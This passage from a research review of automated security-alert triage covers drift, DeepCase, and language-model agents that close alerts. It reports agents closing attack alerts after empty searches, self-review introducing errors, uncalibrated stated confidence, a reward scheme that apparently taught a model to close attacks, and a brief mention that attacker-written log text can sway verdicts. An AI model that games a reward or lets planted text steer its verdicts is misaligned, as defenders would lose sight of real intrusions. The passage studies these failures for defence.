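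Yang, Guo and colleagues found that CADE outperformed Transcend's approach. Barbero and colleagues object, in the revised version of their paper, that the comparison used an arbitrary nonconformity measure and left out Transcend's thresholds. A team could combine the two methods by using CADE's learned distance as Transcend's nonconformity measure.

*MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2025) also measures distance from class centres, and reports an AUROC of 0.911 on unseen malware. The result deserves little weight. The paper states that training needs no unfamiliar examples, but its description of the training data includes some. One table gives 0.940 as a false-positive rate, while another gives it as a true-positive rate. The method also treats a file as familiar only if it is within one standard deviation of some class. If distances are normally distributed, about a third of a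 class's own members fall outside that range.

A different approach is to describe drift in terms an analyst would recognise. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites Dream, a system that uses concepts of app behaviour to detect and explain drift in Android malware.

### Responding to drift

Deferral sends individual alerts to an analyst, but the model stays out of date until someone updates it. In the standard response, analysts label the deferred alerts, and engineers add them to the training data, retrain the ranker and recalibrate the thresholds.

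The main obstacle is the supply of labels, since correct malware labels often arrive long after the files (*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, 2026). A team that waits for the error rate to rise may learn of drift too late. For this reason, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) favours methods that compare the data directly. It describes sudden drift as the easiest kind to detect, and gradual or recurring drift as harder.

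Recurring drift also complicates the choice of reference data. If a system keeps only the past three months of alerts, those from the annual financial closing will look new every year. A longer history would include last year's closing alerts, but also old activity that no longer represents the network.

Barrett and colleagues' system retrains and recalibrates on a rolling set of recent traffic whenever it detects drift. Checking after every network flow caused 172 recalibrations in one test. A controller that checked more often during drift and less often in quiet periods reduced this to 2, with no loss in F1.

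Rolling updates can also make a missed attack look familiar. Suppose 1,100 alerts from the break-in at the supercomputing center entered a benign calibration set of 10,000. The next equally strange alert would have a p-value of about 1,101 / 10,001, or 0.11. The system would close that alert because its p-value is above the threshold of 0.01.

Letting the model label its own new examples saves analysts' time but carries a similar risk. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself this way. It held up for most of a two-year test, then deteriorated over the last four months as it trained on its own wrong labels.

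Recent systems defer some decisions to people and ask them to label selected examples. *Continual Drift Detection and Adaptation for Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) describes a system that groups similar examples and asks analysts to label the uncertain ones. It reports that the false-negative rate fell from 26% to 11% on two public datasets.

*DRMD* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to Android malware detection. With rejection, its performance averaged over time was 14.5 points above the baselines, but the benefit varied greatly between tests (standard deviation 12.9 points). Without rejection or new labels, it was 3.7 points worse than the best baseline in one setting.

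P-values and CADE's distance, like other scores calculated from an alert's features, cannot detect a change in what a familiar alert means. Analysts will discover the change only if they read some alerts that the system scores as familiar.

### Deferring sequences with DeepCase

*DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) applies deferral to security alerts instead of malware files. It is designed to assess an alert using the events around it. For example, a new administrator account may be routine after a help-desk request but suspicious after 50 failed logins.

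The system works in four steps:

1. A neural network reads the sequence of recent alerts on a machine and predicts an alert from its context. An attention mechanism gives each earlier alert a weight for how much it contributed to the prediction.
2. A second component compares these weights and groups sequences in which similar earlier alerts mattered.
3. Analysts read a sample from each cluster and label the whole cluster.
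4. The system compares each new sequence with the labelled clusters. If it matches a benign cluster, the system can close it.

DeepCase defers the alerts that it leaves unscored, either because the network's confidence is low or because the sequence fits no known cluster.

Labelling whole clusters lets an analyst classify thousands of similar sequences after reading ten, if the clusters are consistent. But one wrong label also affects every later sequence that matches the cluster.

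#### The 2025 re-test

Turcotte and colleagues, who built the competing system AACT, re-tested DeepCase on the AIT alert dataset described earlier, which contains simulated attacks on eight test networks. On average, DeepCase left 8,558 of 127,152 alerts unscored, 6,389 of them from attacks. Recall was 67% when the unscored attack alerts were counted as misses and 93% when they were excluded.

Neither figure describes a SOC where analysts read the deferred alerts. If they read all of them and recognised every attack, recall would be higher than 93%, because the only missed attacks would be those DeepCase had wrongly closed. If nobody read them, recall would be 67%, even though DeepCase had correctly not labelled those alerts benign.

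The exact percentages are uncertain because the published results are inconsistent. Turcotte and colleagues report that AACT removed 95.45% of alerts from the queue and caught 91% of attack alerts. Removing that share of the 127,152 alerts in the test set would leave about 5,800, fewer than the 6,389 attack alerts that DeepCase alone left unscored. The percentages and counts may be based on different totals.

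The test may also have put DeepCase at a disadvantage. Turcotte and colleagues mostly used its default settings and treated alerts from all eight networks as if they came from one source, because they had too little data to train a separate model for each. Ndichu and colleagues place the original DeepCase study in their highest category of evidence, which covers peer-reviewed systems tested with analysts in real operations.

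Reading the unscored alerts one by one would take about 713 hours at 12 an hour. Clustering reduces this work because 6,725 of the alerts formed 99 new groups. If analysts read ten sequences from each group and the other 1,833 alerts individually, they would read 2,823 items in about 235 hours.

A team that defers unfamiliar alerts to analysts has to set aside analyst time to read them before it turns on automatic closure. When it measures recall, it should count a deferred attack as caught only if an analyst read the alert in time and recognised the attack.

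## Language models that close alerts

Deferral sends an unfamiliar alert to a person. Some newer triage systems instead send alerts to an agent, a language model that can run searches and act on the results. An agent doesn't need a history of similar alerts, so it might recognise an attack that a ranker would score near zero. In two detailed tests from 2026, however, agents often closed attack alerts as benign.

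### How an agent triages an alert

An agent usually works in a loop:

1. A program gives the model the alert, some instructions and a list of searches it can request.
2. The model requests a search, such as all alerts from the same machine in the past hour.
3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
4. The model either requests another search or gives a verdict, usually with reasons and a confidence level.
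5. The program closes the alert if the verdict is "benign" and otherwise escalates it.

The model chooses the searches and when to stop, so a "benign" verdict can follow a thorough investigation or almost none.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an alert about an employee logging in to a mail server. An agent found seven successful logins from the same internal address in three minutes and proposed escalating it. A second agent pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The system correctly closed the alert.

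Other systems fix more of the steps in advance. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as unusual logins or new user accounts. Other agents run each workflow's searches and apply its criteria. For example, two logins more than 500 miles apart need action if nobody could have travelled that far in the time between them.

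Fixed workflows make investigations more consistent, but a new kind of alert may not fit any of them. The system also labels an alert "undetermined" when there is too little evidence, and this is one of its four categories that need no action. A team that closed every alert in those categories would close some only because the agents had found too little about them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the data and incomplete search results can affect their system.

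### What "unfamiliar" means for a language model

A team that uses a commercial language model generally doesn't know what text the developer trained it on, so it lacks the reference data it would have if it had trained its own ranker. That text probably includes published attack reports and software manuals but not the team's own logs.

An alert can be new to the SOC and familiar to the model, or the reverse. If attackers start misusing an administration tool, the SOC may have no past examples, but the model may have learned about the technique from published reports. A backup program written in-house may set off an alert every night, so analysts know it well, but the model has no information about it unless the prompt or a search supplies some.

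This also makes agents hard to test on new attacks. Researchers can leave an attack type out of any extra training they do, but they can't remove it from the developer's original training data. The logs used in a test may also be in that data. For example, Tsegai and colleagues tested a model from April 2025 on logs that had been public since 2022.

A team can still measure how much an alert differs from the team's past alerts by calculating an out-of-distribution score outside the language model. A high score would show that the team has little record of how similar alerts turned out, even if the alert is not new to the model. That is a good reason to send the alert to a person.

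### Why stated confidence is a weak substitute

Many systems rely on the model's stated confidence instead. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes an option that closes alerts when a model classifies them as false positives with confidence above a threshold the team sets. The option is off by default, and Elastic recommends comparing the model's verdicts with analysts' decisions before turning it on.

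The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so the number may not match how often the model is right. Canale checked the confidence of two Google models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite did no better than that, scoring 0.25, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

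Several smaller models that Canale trained output a confidence of 0.9 on every alert, because every training example contained that number. A rule that let these models close alerts only at a confidence of 0.9 or more would never have stopped them from closing one.

Even well-calibrated confidence would not measure how unfamiliar an alert is. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 verdicts, each with a confidence of 0.95, and 950 are correct. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if ten of the alerts came from a new kind of attack, all ten could be among the 50 errors.

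Canale recommends calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict and calibrating it on labelled alerts kept out of training, but did not test this method. The accuracy of the confidence score would still depend on whether new alerts resembled the ones used for calibration.

### Five methods on ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that tests whether agents gather enough evidence before they close an alert. They replayed four days of logs from one of the eight AIT test networks into a working SIEM system. Each agent received one alert at a time and could search for related alerts, users and addresses, count alerts, and look for spikes or rare combinations.

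The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 51.6% |
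| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate investigations and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 70.2% |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification missed the most, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

#### Closing an alert after an empty search

The agents often closed an alert when their searches returned nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five methods closed at least 88% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, and Direct-Prompt closed 80%.

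An empty search result shows only that the system found no match for that query. The agent may have searched the wrong hour or used the wrong name. Across all five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) came from attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so these closures were no more reliable than closing alerts at random.

This problem could be worse for unfamiliar attacks, since a search may return nothing because the attack is new. For example, an agent that searches past logs for the fingerprint of a new malicious file will find no earlier record. The benchmark did not test this directly.

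A team could forbid agents from closing an alert when every search returned nothing. In this test, the rule would have caught 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts, about a third. It would also have escalated 937 more benign alerts, or 18% of all the benign alerts the agents investigated. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day could not handle false alarms at that rate, so it would be better for the agent to try other searches first.

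Agents also tended to find less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Three other methods showed the same pattern.

#### Reviewing their own decisions

Self-review made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and turning 79 correct decisions into mistakes. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132.

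Self-Refine mostly changed closures into escalations, which increased its false alarms from 8 to 65. In 74 of its 95 changes, it had found no new records and only reinterpreted the evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification's review erred in the other direction, which was more dangerous because it reduced the number of attack alerts escalated from 121 to 67.

#### How narrow the test was

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from directory enumeration, in which an attacker requests many web addresses to find hidden pages. Another 94 came from scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and only five came from anything else. Both kinds of scan are well known, so the benchmark shows that agents can miss ordinary attacks, but it doesn't show how they handle new ones.

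Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, better than any agent in the study. A ranker trained on labelled examples from this network could probably have learned to do the same. The agents had no such examples, and a SOC facing a new kind of attack wouldn't have them either.

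### AIDA, a design based on these failures

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, a system that divides triage between three agents. The first investigates the alert and proposes a verdict. The second looks for errors in that verdict, using the same evidence but without access to the first agent's reasoning. The third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence, for up to three rounds. It can close an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation is sufficiently complete.

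AIDA, also run with GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the share that came from attacks, and only 12 of the escalated alerts were false alarms, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. At that rate, the SOC in the earlier example, with 10,000 alerts a day, would get about 117 false alarms daily. It would pay roughly $1,100 a day at the reported cost of about 11 cents an alert.

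AIDA had an advantage in this comparison because failures on the test alerts had shaped its design. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted its instructions using 170 separate alerts, but these came from the same network and the same four days.

The results also suggest that the debate between agents did not cause the fall in missed attacks. The third agent overruled the first on 31 alerts, each time correctly closing a benign alert that the first had proposed escalating. The first agent's proposals alone would therefore also have missed only 3.1% of attacks.

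That agent is told that an empty search is not evidence of harmless activity and that, for scans, the alert itself may contain the only sign of an attack. These instructions address the main failure and the most common kind of attack in the earlier test, so they may explain much of the improvement. A single agent with the same instructions might catch nearly as many attacks. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system, but raised more false alarms.

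A test on a second AIT network provides better evidence that AIDA can work on other alerts. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a sample of 337, with two false alarms. The attacks were more varied and included password cracking and data theft. But with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. AIDA missed the one alert after searching for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert.

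Some attacks will remain hard to recognise however carefully an agent reads the logs. Three of AIDA's seven misses in the main test had log entries that differed from benign ones only in the time and a process number. AIDA's performance also depended on the choice of model, with F1 scores ranging from 0.10 to 0.95 across five freely downloadable models.

### False alarms removed and attacks lost

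Canale counted whole attacks as well as attack alerts, to find out how many attacks disappear entirely when a language model closes alerts.

Canale's simulated company had 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. The system raised an alert when a person, machine or service had a high enough combined risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model then received the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as an employee's role and usual working hours. If the model labelled the alert "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

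One two-day simulation contained 73 attacks, and the earlier stages raised at least one alert for 39 of them. The two Google models had these results:

| | No language model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Attack alerts closed | 0 of 59 | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | 0 of 39 | 17 of 39 (44%) | 12 of 39 (31%) |

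Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also hid about a third or more of the attacks the system had already found. When Gemini 4 could run its own searches, it hid 9 of the 39 attacks, with 9.3 false alarms a day.

None of the models' answers cited an event that was missing from the logs they received, so their mistakes came from misjudging real events. Background information on employees and services helped. Without it, the share of all attacks that still reached analysts with flash-lite fell from 30% to 21%. Text that attackers write into the logs can also sway a model's verdict.

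### Training a small model to triage

An organisation that can't send its logs to an outside company may prefer to train its own model. Canale tested this approach with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that anyone can download, using simulator alerts whose correct answers were known.

In the first stage, supervised training, the model learned from examples of correct verdicts. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each alert, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Canale left ten attack types out of this training to test the model on them. Four of those types produced alerts that reached the model, 83 in all.

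| Training | Familiar-type attack alerts closed | Held-out-type attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the examples | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

Before any of this training, the model closed all 83 alerts from the held-out attack types, so even one supervised pass taught it something that carried over to new attacks. A second pass helped further and removed just as many false alarms. In all six runs, reinforcement learning made the model close more attack alerts of every kind.

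In every version, the model closed a larger share of attack alerts from held-out types than from familiar ones. The exact percentages are less certain, because 56 of the 83 alerts from held-out types involved a single type of attack, using emergency access when there was no emergency. The result for two supervised passes also comes from a single training run.

#### Whether the reward encouraged closing

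Canale suggests that the scoring system itself encouraged the model to close alerts. Leaving out the points for citing evidence, an answer earned these rewards, where p is the probability that the alert comes from an attack:

| Verdict | Reward if attack | Reward if benign | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (close) | −1 | +1 | 1 − 2p |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5p |
| Malicious (escalate) | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5p − 0.5 |

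If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing the alert earns more on average than asking for a review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4. At p = 0.3, closing earns 0.4 on average and asking for a review earns 0.15, though few SOCs would want to close such an alert.

Canale hypothesises that the model learned this incentive and assigned the lowest probability of attack to attacks of types it had not trained on. That would explain why it closed so many of these attacks. But the model always reported a confidence of 0.9, so its estimate of p was not observable.

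As a partial test, Canale increased the penalty for closing an attack alert from 1 to 5, so that closing was the better choice only when p was below about 0.15. The share of attack alerts of held-out types that the model closed fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs but rose from 68% to 70% in another.

The test was weaker than it looks because this form of reinforcement learning rescales the rewards within each group of eight answers to the same alert. Suppose the model sends an attack alert for review in seven answers and closes it in the eighth. After rescaling, the closure scores −2.47 whether the original penalty was 1 or 5. The larger penalty matters only when a group contains at least three different rewards.

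In a single run whose training examples included all attack types, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts that the model closed from 27% to 16%. This complicates the explanation for the harm in the six other runs. That harm is therefore better established than its cause, although all six runs started from the same supervised model.

### Limits on what a model may close

Canale's proposed remedy is to decide in advance which alerts the model may close. The complete system follows a fixed policy:

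1. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go to analysts without passing through the model, as do rare and severe signals.
2. The model reads the remaining alerts and can close one only if its verdict is "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.
3. All other alerts go to analysts.

The system also uses better-tuned detection rules and combines signals from connected people, machines and services, so that an attack on one can raise alerts about the others.

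Canale tested it in three two-day simulations with 209 attacks. Without the language model, the system detected 127 attacks with 17.8 false alarms a day. Of those attacks, 102 would reach analysts regardless of the model's verdicts, and the other 25 depended on them. Gemini 4 reduced the false alarms to 5.8 a day without hiding any of the 25, for an overall recall of 0.61. It closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each attack had another alert that remained open.

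Zero losses among 25 attacks is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. In three new simulations, which Canale generated after fixing the design, Gemini 4 hid four detected attacks. Recall was 0.57, again with 5.8 false alarms a day.

Most of the improvement over the simpler system came from better detection before alerts reached the model. In one simulation, Gemini 4 had a recall of 0.37 with the simpler method of combining signals and 0.67 with the improved one, at the same false-alarm rate. Removing the limits on what the model could close had a smaller effect: it hid four more attacks across the first three simulations. Sending high-risk alerts to analysts first, rather than blocking the model's closures afterwards, changed no decisions but reduced calls to the model by 19%.

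#### Attack types the system was not tuned for

The system detected only 14 of 81 attacks (17%) from the ten types that Canale had not used to tune the detection rules, compared with 113 of 128 (88%) from the other types. These figures were the same without the language model, so the difference came from the earlier stages, which had failed to raise an alert for most of the new attacks.

A policy based on risk scores cannot fix this. It keeps an attack from being hidden only if the detectors raise an alert and give it a high score, which they are less likely to do for an unfamiliar attack. If the alert has a lower score, the model can still hide it. In the three new simulations, Gemini 4 hid 2 of the 16 detected attacks of held-out types and 2 of the 112 other detected attacks. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but the higher rate for held-out types fits the concern.

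The overall results probably overstate how well the system would work in a real company. The simulation had complete logs and about 49 attacks a day, far more than a company with 200 employees would normally face. On the real Los Alamos logs, where novelty signals had overwhelmed the detectors, Canale's systems found red-team activity only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

#### Other limits

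A system can also require a minimum amount of investigation. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that cannot give a verdict until it has gathered supporting evidence from at least two sources. A person must also approve any action against a machine or account. The two-source rule would prevent a closure based on a single search, but both sources may lack information about a new attack.

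Canale also proposes, but does not test, barring the model from closing any alert whose signals were absent from the training history. This could stop the model from closing an alert about a new attack even if the alert's risk score was low. The rule would also send analysts the alerts from every new software rollout, as would deferral based on an out-of-distribution score.

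## Why closed alerts hide the system's mistakes

When a ranker or a language model closes an alert, usually nobody investigates it, so the team does not learn whether it came from an attack. Any attack among the closed alerts is therefore missing from the records the team uses to judge the system. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have known outcomes.

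Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts in a month, and 200 of them come from attacks, one alert for each attack. The system closes 60,000 alerts, including 20 from attacks. Analysts read the other 40,000 and correctly identify all 180 attacks among them.

| | Team's records | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 180 | 200 |
| Attacks closed | 0 | 20 |
| False-negative rate | 0 / 180 = 0% | 20 / 200 = 10% |
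| False omission rate | 0 / 60,000 = 0% | 20 / 60,000 = 0.03% |
| Precision | 180 / 40,000 = 0.45% | 180 / 40,000 = 0.45% |

The recorded precision is correct because it depends only on alerts that analysts read. The recorded false-negative rate would be 0% however badly the system performed. If it closed 100 of the 200 attacks, analysts would find the other 100, and the records would show 0 misses out of 100. Ndichu and colleagues report that the target for production systems is typically a false-negative rate below 2%. This system appears to meet that target, but its true rate is five times the limit.

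The records can also make a better system look worse. For example, a new ranker tested on the same month's alerts might escalate 15 of the 20 attacks that the old system closed, but close 5 of the 180 that analysts found. It would miss 10 attacks in total, so its true false-negative rate would be 5%, half the old system's. On the team's records, however, it would miss 5 of 180 attacks (2.8%) and the old system would miss none. If the records mark closed alerts as benign, the 15 extra attacks it catches would also count as false alarms. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the evaluation data come from the same decisions that people hope to improve.

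*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that person, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. The paper's method, contraction, uses differences between judges to compare a model's decisions with human ones. Analysts also differ, so the method might help with alerts that they triage themselves. It is of little use when one system applies the same threshold to every alert, because then nobody investigates anything below the threshold.

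The example also assumes that analysts are always right about the alerts they read. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an attack, that miss is also absent from the records of any system that uses analysts' decisions as labels, such as the one described in *REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert triage in companies.

### Learning from one-sided feedback

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gives a mathematical account of a learner that accepts or rejects each item in a series but finds out whether it was right only when it accepts. Someone sorting apples by taste has the same problem, since a discarded apple might have been good. In triage, accepting means escalating the alert, so analysts soon discover a wrong escalation, but a wrong closure can go uncorrected indefinitely.

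Suppose a learner predicts that one kind of alert is harmless, and 10,000 such alerts arrive, either all harmless or all attacks. If the learner always found out whether each alert was an attack, it would make at most one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it has to escalate some alerts against its own prediction to find out. If it escalates 1% at random and the alerts are harmless, analysts waste about 100 investigations. If they are attacks, the learner misses about 99 on average before the first escalation reveals the truth. Escalating more often reduces missed attacks but increases wasted work. A system with a fixed threshold never makes these checks, so it could miss all 10,000 attacks.

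For T alerts, the best balance is to escalate a share of 1/√T, which limits either kind of mistake to about √T. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this pattern is general. When some rule available to the learner fits every case perfectly, the number of mistakes stays constant, grows with √T or grows in proportion to T, depending on the task. The √T growth does not occur with full feedback.

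The checks need not be random. Almost all earlier methods for this problem used randomness, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) presents a widely applicable method that does not. The theorems are of more limited use to a SOC in practice, because no rule is perfect if analysts disagree and a missed attack usually does far more harm than a wasted investigation. *Apple tasting* (2000), the journal version of the original work, counts these two kinds of mistake separately, which suits triage better than a single total.

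### Two ways to retrain

When engineers retrain a ranker, they can label the alerts it closed as benign or leave them out of the training data.

In an earlier example, analysts had escalated 4 of 400 alerts from a general rule about programs that disable logging, so the ranker gave similar alerts a score of 0.01. Suppose that the system closes everything below 0.02. Attackers start to use such a program, and each month brings 400 more of these alerts, 20 of them from attacks. The system closes them all. Retraining every month on all the data so far would give these scores:

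| Months of new alerts | Closed alerts labelled benign | Closed alerts left out | Every alert labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 / 400 = 0.010 | 4 / 400 = 0.010 | 4 / 400 = 0.010 |
| 1 | 4 / 800 = 0.005 | 4 / 400 = 0.010 | 24 / 800 = 0.030 |
| 2 | 4 / 1,200 = 0.003 | 4 / 400 = 0.010 | 44 / 1,200 = 0.037 |

With correct labels, the score would pass the threshold after one month and analysts would start to see the attacks. Labelling the closed alerts benign instead trains the ranker on its own errors. The score falls each month, and the growing number of examples makes the low score look better supported.

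*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) reports that this practice is common in fraud detection, although there the missing labels are for cases the system blocks rather than cases it dismisses. When a bank blocks a new account as fraudulent, it never learns whether the applicant was honest, but it may still use the case as an example of fraud in the next round of training.

#### What happens when the closed alerts are left out

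Leaving closed alerts out of training avoids these false labels, which is why Sophos's AACT excludes its own closures. But the score in the table then stays at 0.01, because there is no new evidence to change it. If the team also discards old data, it eventually loses the original 400 alerts, and the ranker has to score this kind of alert without any examples of it.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that a model trained only on investigated cases estimates a different probability from the one the team wants. The team wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an alert with features X is an attack, but the model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that somebody chose to investigate the alert.

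Statisticians often correct for uneven selection by weighting. If analysts investigate one in 50 alerts of some kind, each investigated alert counts 50 times in training. This works only if every kind of alert has some chance of being investigated. Alerts that the system always closes are never investigated, so there are no examples to weight.

Retraining on the remaining data can even move a model away from the right answer. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, using a deliberately extreme case. In triage terms, every alert is an attack, and 90% of alerts belong to group A and 10% to group B. The model has one adjustable parameter, θ ≥ 0. Raising θ raises group B's scores and lowers group A's.

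With all the labels, the best choice is θ = 0, which scores both groups 0.5. But if θ starts slightly above zero, the system escalates only group B, and retraining on group B alone then pushes θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, group B scores 0.993 and group A scores 0.007, although every alert in group A is an attack. This can happen without any drift in the alerts. A more flexible model could score the two groups separately, but it would still have no labels from group A.

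#### Why ordinary tests miss the damage

A test on labelled alerts may not reveal the problem, because it omits the same alerts as the training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff learn how a case turned out only if they investigate it. In partly simulated data, a model trained only on investigated cases performed badly on cases that staff had confidently screened out, but this was visible only when the test included those cases. On the real data, the model's predictions mostly matched the staff's decisions, so selective labels do not always cause serious errors.

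One proposal is to fill the gap with expert judgement. If staff almost never investigate a certain kind of case, the training data would include such cases with the outcome that the staff predicted. This is reasonable when the staff are consistent because of their expertise. It would be risky for automatic closure, because a ranker that closes every alert of some kind is perfectly consistent even when it is wrong.

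Valdrighi and colleagues suggest a more cautious method. The team training the model sets a range for the probability that each unlabelled case is positive, then trains the model for the worst case within those ranges. In simulated lending decisions, the results came close to those from training with every label. A range from 0 to 1 is always correct but provides no information. A SOC would need evidence to justify a narrower range for closed alerts, and the most direct way to get it is to investigate some of them.

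### Exclusions that accumulate in detection rules

People also hide alerts by hand. When a detection rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainer can add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not fire. For example, one rule in the Sigma format detects programs that read the memory of a Windows process holding login credentials. In November 2021, a maintainer added the Windows program taskhostw.exe to the rule's exclusions.

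Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, measured how such exclusions build up. They analysed 8,234 changes to the detection logic of 2,355 rules in SigmaHQ, a public repository, over about nine years. A program recorded a new exclusion when a change increased the number of exclusion conditions, or of values listed in them, but not the number of conditions that make the rule fire. Counting conditions alone would have missed the 31% of new exclusions that, like the taskhostw.exe entry, only added a value to an existing list.

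The program counted 1,642 changes that added exclusions and 304 that withdrew them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more than they began with and 37 with fewer, a ratio of 13 to 1. The average also rose, from under 0.1 net exclusions per rule in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth did not come only from having more rules.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 89.9% of exclusions last at least one year and 86.7% at least three. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for exclusions still in place when the data end. Some apparent removals were only changes of spelling. In one rule with 27 exclusions, 24 were still in force, and the maintainers had rewritten the other three in slightly different forms.

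The study found no evidence that maintainers recheck an exclusion sooner when its rule is the only one covering an attack technique (p = 0.49), but it included just 71 such exclusions, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

The measurements depend on which changes the program classifies as exclusions. One of the researchers labelled 120 changes by hand but could not decide whether 27 of them were exclusions. Among the rest, the program had classified 58 as exclusions, and he confirmed 48 of these, a precision of 83%. Recall was about 91%. No second person checked his labels.

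Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because analysts reconsider a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. This explanation fits their data, but they didn't measure it. Many exclusions may instead last because they are right. The researchers couldn't determine this from their study, because deciding whether the excluded activity is harmless requires knowledge of the network where the rule runs.

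#### How far this resembles learned closure

Exclusions and learned closures both stop people from seeing the cases that would show a decision to be wrong. In other ways they differ:

- A maintainer usually adds an exclusion after seeing a false alarm. A ranker can close a new kind of alert that nobody has ever examined.
- Anyone can read an exclusion in the rule's text, whereas a ranker's reasons for closing an alert may be spread across hundreds of decision trees.
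- An exclusion prevents the alert from existing. A closed alert usually remains in storage, so a person can still read it later.

SigmaHQ is also a shared source of rules, not a working SOC, and teams may add or remove exclusions after downloading the rules. The study is good evidence that hand-written exclusions accumulate in that repository, but it offers only an analogy for what learned systems do.

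Ndichu and colleagues describe systems that use confirmed false positives to recommend changes to detection rules, and warn of "suppression drift" if nobody can audit the process. If such a system treated closed alerts as confirmed false positives, one mistake by the ranker could lead to a rule change that stops similar alerts from being raised, so even a corrected ranker would not receive them.

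### Whether missed attacks surface later

One objection is that a closed alert is rarely the last chance to find an attack. The intruder may set off other alerts, a customer may notice something wrong, or investigators may discover the earlier break-in while responding to a later incident.

When a system closes one alert from an attack, another may still reveal it. In Canale's simulation, more than half of the detected attacks still had at least one open alert after triage by either Google model. But alerts from one attack often involve the same machine, user and program, so whatever lowers one score may lower the other. A system with a 10% chance of closing each of two alerts would close both 1% of the time if the decisions were independent, but more often if the same factors lowered both scores. Even if the second alert leads to the attack being caught, the first stays mislabelled unless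 someone traces the incident back and relabels it.

Customers and investigators tend to discover fraud and intrusions late. Card fraud is relatively easy to discover, since cardholders can check every payment on a statement. Yet *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a real system in which only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days. A company gets no such statement when an intruder copies its files. Companies can also fail to act on outside warnings, as 3CX did.

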